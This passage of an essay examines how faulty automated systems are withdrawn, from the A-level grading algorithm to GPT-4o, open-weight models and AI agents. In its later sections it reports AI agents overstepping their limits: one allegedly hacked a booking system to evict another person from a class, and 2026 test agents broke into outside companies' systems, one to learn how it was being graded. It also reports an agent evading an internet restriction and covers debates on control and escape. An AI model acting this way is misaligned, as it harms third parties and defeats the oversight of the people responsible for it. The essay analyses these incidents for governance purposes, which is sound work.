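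When the results came out on 13 August, nearly 40 per cent of A-level grades were lower than the teachers had proposed. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a paper named after a chant from the student protests, argues that it was reasonable to adjust for how a school's teachers had graded in the past, but unfair to force the grades to follow the school's record so closely, because a grade is supposed to reflect what one pupil achieved. Legal researchers had warned in July that strong pupils at weak schools could lose out.

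The government abandoned the model on 17 August. Pupils received their teachers' grades instead, or the model's where those were higher. Few organisations have corrected so many automated decisions so quickly. This was possible because most of what the table above lists for decommissioning was already in place. Exam boards knew exactly which pupils the model had graded and had a complete set of substitute grades on file.

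Even so, four days was long enough for some pupils to lose a university place, and the government and the universities had to make more places available. Administrative Law Matters' *Algorithms, Administrative Law and Administrative Justice* doubts that the courts could have done much for them. A judge might have declared the grades unlawful but would have been unlikely to order a university to admit anyone. It argues that pupils needed an appeal to a person who could look at an odd result and change it.

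The harm done by the Arkansas formula was harder to repair. It had cut disabled people's hours of home care, and nobody in the state government could tell one woman why she had lost hers. Unlike the pupils' grades, the lost care could not be restored afterwards, so the only remedy left was money. Under a settlement, the state paid $460,000 to three people who had sued, an average of about $153,000 each, while hundreds of others with similar losses got nothing.

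The state had to pay the whole sum, although an outside organisation, interRAI, had developed the algorithm. LBC's *Fujitsu allowed to bid for Government contracts despite Horizon fallout* reported in July 2026 that Fujitsu also hadn't yet compensated the branch managers directly, though it was discussing a contribution with the government. A supplier that doesn't expect to pay for a fault has less reason to tell its other customers about it.

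In most of the cases that Johnson and colleagues studied, the system's owner didn't revisit past decisions. As far as they could find, nobody rescreened the CVs that a hiring tool had rejected or reopened the child welfare cases that a score had helped to close. The Dutch government was an exception, and paid €30,000 to each family it had falsely accused of benefit fraud.

Upol Ehsan and colleagues use the term "algorithmic imprint" for the effects that remain in an organisation's data, its habits or people's expectations after an algorithm has gone. The UK Home Office's software for sorting visa applications shows how such effects can remain in data. It rated each application red, amber or green, partly by nationality. Officials scrutinised red applications more, so they refused more of them. The software then counted those refusals as evidence against the nationality and rated more applicants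 of that nationality red.

The Home Office scrapped the tool in August 2020 after a legal challenge. This ended the feedback loop but left the refusals in the records, so a new model trained on them could learn the same bias. The benefits office would have the same problem if a cleaner's file still said "overpaid" after the program had gone. Orders to delete a model don't solve this, because they cover the model and the data behind it but not the decisions that people made with its help. The owner has to correct or at least mark those decisions before anyone uses them again.

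The product may also survive after customers stop using it. PredPol sold software that predicted where crimes would happen. The Los Angeles police stopped using it in 2020, and other cities dropped it too, but the company still had contracts with dozens of American cities, many of them undisclosed. It then changed its name to Geolitica and replaced a slogan about predictive policing with one about "Data-Driven Community Policing". In 2023 SoundThinking, another police technology company, bought some of Geolitica's intellectual property, and it still maintains versions of the software. Police who have never heard of PredPol could buy a later version without finding out why Los Angeles stopped using the original. A public register would help if it listed retired systems as well as current ones, and recorded each system's supplier, any earlier names and, if it was retired, why its use ended.

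### When the old process is no better

The case against removing a faulty system is that its replacement may do the work worse. Amsterdam went back to caseworkers whose bias it had already measured. After Michigan's automated system wrongly accused thousands of people of benefit fraud, the state returned to having staff assess suspected cases. Redden and colleagues favour the return to human assessment because people can discuss a decision with an official, but they admit that human assessment has its own biases.

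Teachers in England knew their pupils but did not grade them to a common standard. The share of A-levels with one of the top two grades rose from about 25 per cent in 2019 to about 38 per cent. That probably helped pupils with generous teachers more than pupils with strict ones, and it made the grades harder for universities to use. A fairer repair may have been possible, such as adjusting each school's grades only for its teachers' past generosity and adding a proper appeal. But nobody could have designed and tested that in the few days before universities filled their places, and an owner under that kind of pressure can switch only to a substitute that already exists.

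The older process may also have hidden faults. Before Horizon, some post office branches used a program called Capture. A 2024 report by the consultancy Kroll found that Capture was probably faulty too, and the government now compensates people for the losses it caused. In October 2026 the government announced an investigation into other software from before Horizon. Returning to the previous system in 2009 might therefore have produced false shortfalls too.

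Removing a system can also hurt people it was helping. The councils' fraud software slowed down claims it marked as high-risk, but Administrative Law Matters points out that it may also have cleared many claimants whom an official would otherwise have investigated. In Boston, school officials used an algorithm to plan bus routes that would make pick-up times fairer between communities. Parents whom nobody had consulted protested at the disruption, and the city dropped the new routes. Families who would have gained from the new times had less reason to protest, and they had to wait while officials and parents worked out another schedule.

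None of this justifies keeping a system that is stopping people's rent money on bad evidence. But the replacement needs testing too, just as Amsterdam's caseworkers needed testing, and the old program can help with that. The benefits office could switch off the automatic suspensions at once and let caseworkers decide every claim, while the program kept scoring claims without showing anyone the results. After two months, an independent checker could compare the program's scores with the caseworkers' decisions on a random sample of claims. If the caseworkers flagged shift workers just as unfairly, the office would know that removing the program was not enough to fix the problem.

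Sometimes an owner can keep the useful part of a system and drop the rest. The Canadian government also uses an algorithm to sort some visa applications, but the algorithm sorts them by complexity and doesn't predict which ones will fail. It finds the simplest applicants eligible without an official's review, and a separate check decides whether they may enter the country. Officials examine the others in the ordinary way, with no red label to make them suspicious. The design could still go wrong, for instance if officials began to treat complicated files as dubious. But if Canada had to switch the algorithm off, the main effect on applicants would be a longer wait, and the officials who would take over the work already do it every day.

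## Where a narrow task no longer means a narrow system

Canada's visa algorithm can only sort applications, so however badly it fails, it can't write an email or log in to another department's computers. Many newer single-task products lack this built-in limit because they run on general-purpose models. The hopeful claim about narrow systems depends on people being able to recognise errors, correct them, hold someone responsible for them and remove the system without too much expense or disruption. A general-purpose model can make each of these harder, though rarely all of them at once.

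### One task on a general-purpose model

Suppose the benefits office buys an assistant that explains decisions to claimants. It has one job, though the language model inside it could do many others. Anthony Aguirre (2025), a physicist who runs the non-profit Future of Life Institute, explains in *Keep the Future Human* that a narrow model needs retraining before it can do a new task, while a general one may need only a new instruction. The assistant therefore stays narrow because of the rules around it, and these can fail in ways that a narrow model's lack of ability can't.

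Using a general model for a narrow task mainly weakens the premise that people can recognise errors. Testers can check the uses they foresee, but a general model can also be used in ways nobody thought of. A 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute cites Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically in long conversations. Its developers had evidently not expected anyone to go beyond a handful of exchanges.

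The essay also points out that the same output can be harmless or harmful depending on facts the model doesn't have. A persuasive email may be marketing or part of a fraud. If the assistant says "you have 28 days to appeal", that may be right for one claimant but lead her neighbour, whose letter arrived three weeks ago, to miss the deadline. A reviewer who sees only the sentence can't tell whether it is right.

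It also becomes less clear who is responsible for a fault. Under the EU's AI Act, once the high-risk duties apply, an office that uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose, such as scoring claims, takes on the provider's duties. That gives the claimant someone to hold accountable. But the office didn't see how the supplier trained the model, so it can document only what the supplier tells it.

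### When the supplier changes the model

Many companies used OpenAI's GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, inside narrower products. Its history shows what can happen to anyone who relies on a model someone else controls.

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of the update, reports that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company thought one likely cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of replies that agree with them, so their ratings are a poor way to detect flattery. The update did well in automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery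 and released it anyway.

OpenAI corrected the problem quickly. It finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and began restoring the previous version on Monday 28 April. The rollback took about 24 hours. A central supplier can act this quickly because it runs the model on its own computers, so any change, including a faulty update, reaches everybody.

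The premise that people can correct the system's behaviour is weaker for a deployer, because the supplier holds that power. Suppliers often let business customers stay on a fixed version, which gives a deployer like the benefits office time to repeat its tests before moving to a new one. This lasts only until the supplier retires the fixed version, so the office's contract should specify how much notice it will get.

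OpenAI found that removing a model could be harder than repairing one. When it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many users protested. Some had built their work routines around the older model, and others described it as a friend or a source of comfort. Within about a day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said paying subscribers could have it back, and he later called the sudden removal a mistake. He also promised plenty of notice if the company withdrew it again.

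On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day, but ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users, so that could have been several hundred thousand people. This time the company went ahead despite protests.

Keeping the model also carried risks. By then several families had sued OpenAI, alleging that conversations with GPT-4o had contributed to a relative's suicide. OpenAI has denied responsibility in at least one of these cases. The families complained partly about the same agreeable manner that some users missed, so neither group's distress is enough to determine when OpenAI should have withdrawn the model. A gradual withdrawal, with support for people who relied on the model, would probably have been kinder than the abrupt one in August.

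The Post Office tried for years to replace Horizon and couldn't, whereas OpenAI could remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT in a day. But the supplier controls the timing, and a small organisation whose only product depends on a retired model may have to find a substitute in weeks, even if its own users had no complaints.

### Models that anyone can copy

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Some developers publish them, so that anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers.

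This is often an advantage for a careful deployer. If the benefits office runs its own copy, no supplier can change the model overnight or retire it. The office can also delete its copy at any time, so its own assistant is as easy to stop as before.

A developer that withdraws a openly released model cannot recall the copies other people have made. The American company Runway released the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 2022. Researchers at Stanford later found child sexual abuse material in a dataset used to train models in this family, and in December 2023 they recommended that, where feasible, distribution of versions without added safeguards should stop. Runway removed its copy from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in August 2024. By then other people had copied and modified the model many times, and those versions remained in circulation.

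Publishing a model's weights makes it harder for anyone with authority to remove the model if it proves faulty. A recall under the AI Act could reach companies that use the model openly, but not an anonymous person with a copy on a laptop. Similarly, a repaired version helps only those who install it. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Aguirre's essay on the Keep the Future Human website, adds that people can usually strip out the safety measures of an openly released model. If someone does harm with a private copy, there may be no supplier with a record of what happened, which makes it harder to get an explanation from anyone.

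### Agents that go beyond their task

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a fully booked fitness class. The agent, which chose its own steps, allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another person from the class.

The task was extremely narrow, and the user got what he had asked for. Anyone who checked only the result would have found no error, because the harm came from the steps the agent took and fell on someone who had never used it. This is a more serious problem for the premise that people can recognise errors than a chatbot's bad answer, which the user can at least read.

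Human review doesn't transfer well to agents either. Baum and colleagues imagine an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for a research leader. If she approves every action, she might as well do the work herself. If she looks only at monthly patterns, she may find out about a leaked manuscript weeks too late.

Baum and colleagues propose that the principal decide beforehand what the agent may do, which values matter, and when it must stop and ask her. Afterwards she reads its logs and revises these terms. Managers delegate to employees in roughly this way, but employees learn an organisation's purposes from colleagues and can say whether they have understood them. Baum and colleagues argue that the principal has to write those purposes down for an agent. This process can fail if she specifies the wrong thing, the software translates it badly, the agent doesn't comply, or nobody inspects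 the results properly.

### Test agents that reached outside systems

In 2026 several developers discovered that their agents had broken into other companies' systems. Hundreds of OpenAI agents taking a security test got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to find out how the test was grading them, according to *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026). *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (Scarcella and Merken, 2026) reports that models from Anthropic and Meta also breached other companies' systems, and *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) adds Google's Gemini. According to IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), nobody had specifically authorised what the models did in the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents it analysed.

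| Developer | Outside organisations reached | When it happened | When it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face and at least one other | 11–13 July (Hugging Face) | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July |
| Anthropic | Three companies | From April | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July |
| Google | Three companies | May | Google announced it on 18 September |

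The announcement dates don't show when Anthropic and Google first knew. But OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack shows that Hugging Face went public before OpenAI had worked out that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face could raise the alarm only because it had noticed the intrusion.

Anthropic found its breaches by reviewing 141,006 past test runs, according to the Hindustan Times opinion piece *Heed Amodei and Altman, frame AI regulations now*. If three of those runs were harmful, a random check of 1,000 would have had only about a 2 per cent chance of including one. Random checks work well for a benefits program that wrongly flags one claim in 20, but they are a poor defence against a failure that happens once in 47,000 runs and does serious damage each time. To guard against such failures, the developer needs barriers that work without anyone watching, and an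 automatic alarm when an agent reaches one.

Once the developers knew, they could stop training and testing. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. Anthropic said at the end of the month that it had halted outside security tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks. On 20 September, about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run, an agent in training got around a restriction on internet access. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Late that month Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

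These pauses were possible because the models still ran on computers the developers controlled. Shelving Astra was much easier than withdrawing GPT-4o, since no member of the public had come to depend on Astra. But switching off a model doesn't undo what it has already done elsewhere. The Anadolu news agency reported that harmful code released by one of Anthropic's models had run on 15 outside systems. The companies also chose to pause their own models, so these cases don't show that anyone else could have ordered a pause in time.

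People disagree about what to call these events. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects that "rogue" makes software sound human and hides more important issues. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, the computer scientist Vishal Misra says the agents did what their training had rewarded and blames extremely lax security. That seems fair but not very reassuring, because it means the developers had rewarded behaviour they didn't want and found out only after it had reached other people's computers.

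### Two views of how to keep control

In the Knight Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they think AI may prove as important as electricity, and that people can keep control of it in much the same way, without drastic new powers. They put little faith in alignment (training a model to behave well) as the main defence, or in having a person approve every action, which they expect to turn into rubber-stamping. They prefer methods that engineers already use elsewhere, such as giving a system access only to what its task requires, making its actions reversible, and installing circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a threshold.

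They expected companies to do much of this out of self-interest, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business, and expected regulation to fill the gaps. Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and led the market, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and closed. They believe safety helped cause the difference, though four companies are a small sample to generalise from.

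Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, reaches a similar conclusion in *It's Just Distributed Computing* (2025). He argues that "AI" is a loose name for many applications built on ordinary chips, networks, data and software, so governments should regulate particular uses instead of AI as such. When a machine doesn't do what people asked for, he sees a familiar problem that programmers can fix once they notice it. This is persuasive for the benefits office's program, but less so for a published model, because the programmers can't reach the copies, or for a fault that takes months to find.

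Aguirre assesses AI systems by three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence, by which he means competence at mental tasks. A system can be very strong in one of them and still be a controllable tool. AlphaGo beat the world's best players at the board game Go but could do nothing else. Systems that combine two need much more careful management. He thinks nobody could reliably control a system with all three at or above the level of the best humans, so nobody should build one. To prevent this, he wants legal caps on the computing power used to train and run a model, and strict liability for developers who combine the three properties, which would make them pay for harm even if they had been careful.

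For less dangerous systems, he also wants developers to do more than promise human control. If a system acts on its own, its developer should state the probability of a given failure and justify the estimate. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already have to do this.

The two sides agree about most of the systems that governments use to score and sort people. Aguirre thinks decent institutions can probably manage tools if they have the will, and Narayanan and Kapoor would expect the same. Both sides also want developers to be liable for harm. Under California's Assembly Bill 316, a company can't defend itself by saying that the AI acted autonomously. But lawyers still dispute whether a developer should pay for any harm or only for harm that reasonable precautions would have prevented, according to Axios.

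### What would settle the argument

In their September 2026 essay on the loss-of-control incidents, Narayanan and Kapoor write that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions without being forced to. They also write that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while developers are still building and testing a model, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as hacking. They maintain that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. If so, the failure was in management, which supports their view that the tools exist but weakens their original belief that market pressure would get companies to use them.

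It is unclear whether those tools will keep working as agents improve. Narayanan and Kapoor are cautiously optimistic, provided that companies and governments invest heavily in the tools. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that outside controls are enough if the system itself can't be trusted. The 2026 incidents don't settle this, because the controls that failed were weak. A better test would have capable agents and independent evaluators spend months trying to get past a well-designed barrier.

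The two sides also differ on whether AI can greatly outperform people at the things that bring power. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI wouldn't meaningfully beat trained humans at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, challenges both predictions. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. This is evidence against the prediction about persuasion but doesn't quite refute it, since Narayanan and Kapoor had said in advance that people often give to charity willingly.

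Aguirre told the Hürriyet Daily News that an agent might also find a way to run on rented or stolen hardware, where its developer couldn't shut it off. None of the incidents above went that far. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, doubts that agents could do this on a large scale, because they would need advanced chips that are scarce and subject to export limits. He told CBS News, in *Could AI really take over the internet?*, that they would need human help to get many more chips.

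Aguirre's proposed caps rely on the same scarcity. Only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, so he thinks governments could check who is using large amounts of computing power. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan replied to such proposals in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. They argued that AI has no physical bottleneck like the enriched uranium in nuclear weapons, that the main techniques are well known, and that rival states can match the best models within months. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather put the effort into making society harder to damage, for example by repairing weak software before attackers find it.

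Both could be partly right. Training the most capable model may always take more chips than anyone can hide, while a model as capable as last year's best becomes cheap enough for many people to run. A cap would then delay dangerous abilities but not prevent them permanently. How much the delay helps depends on whether hospitals, banks and power companies use it to strengthen their defences.
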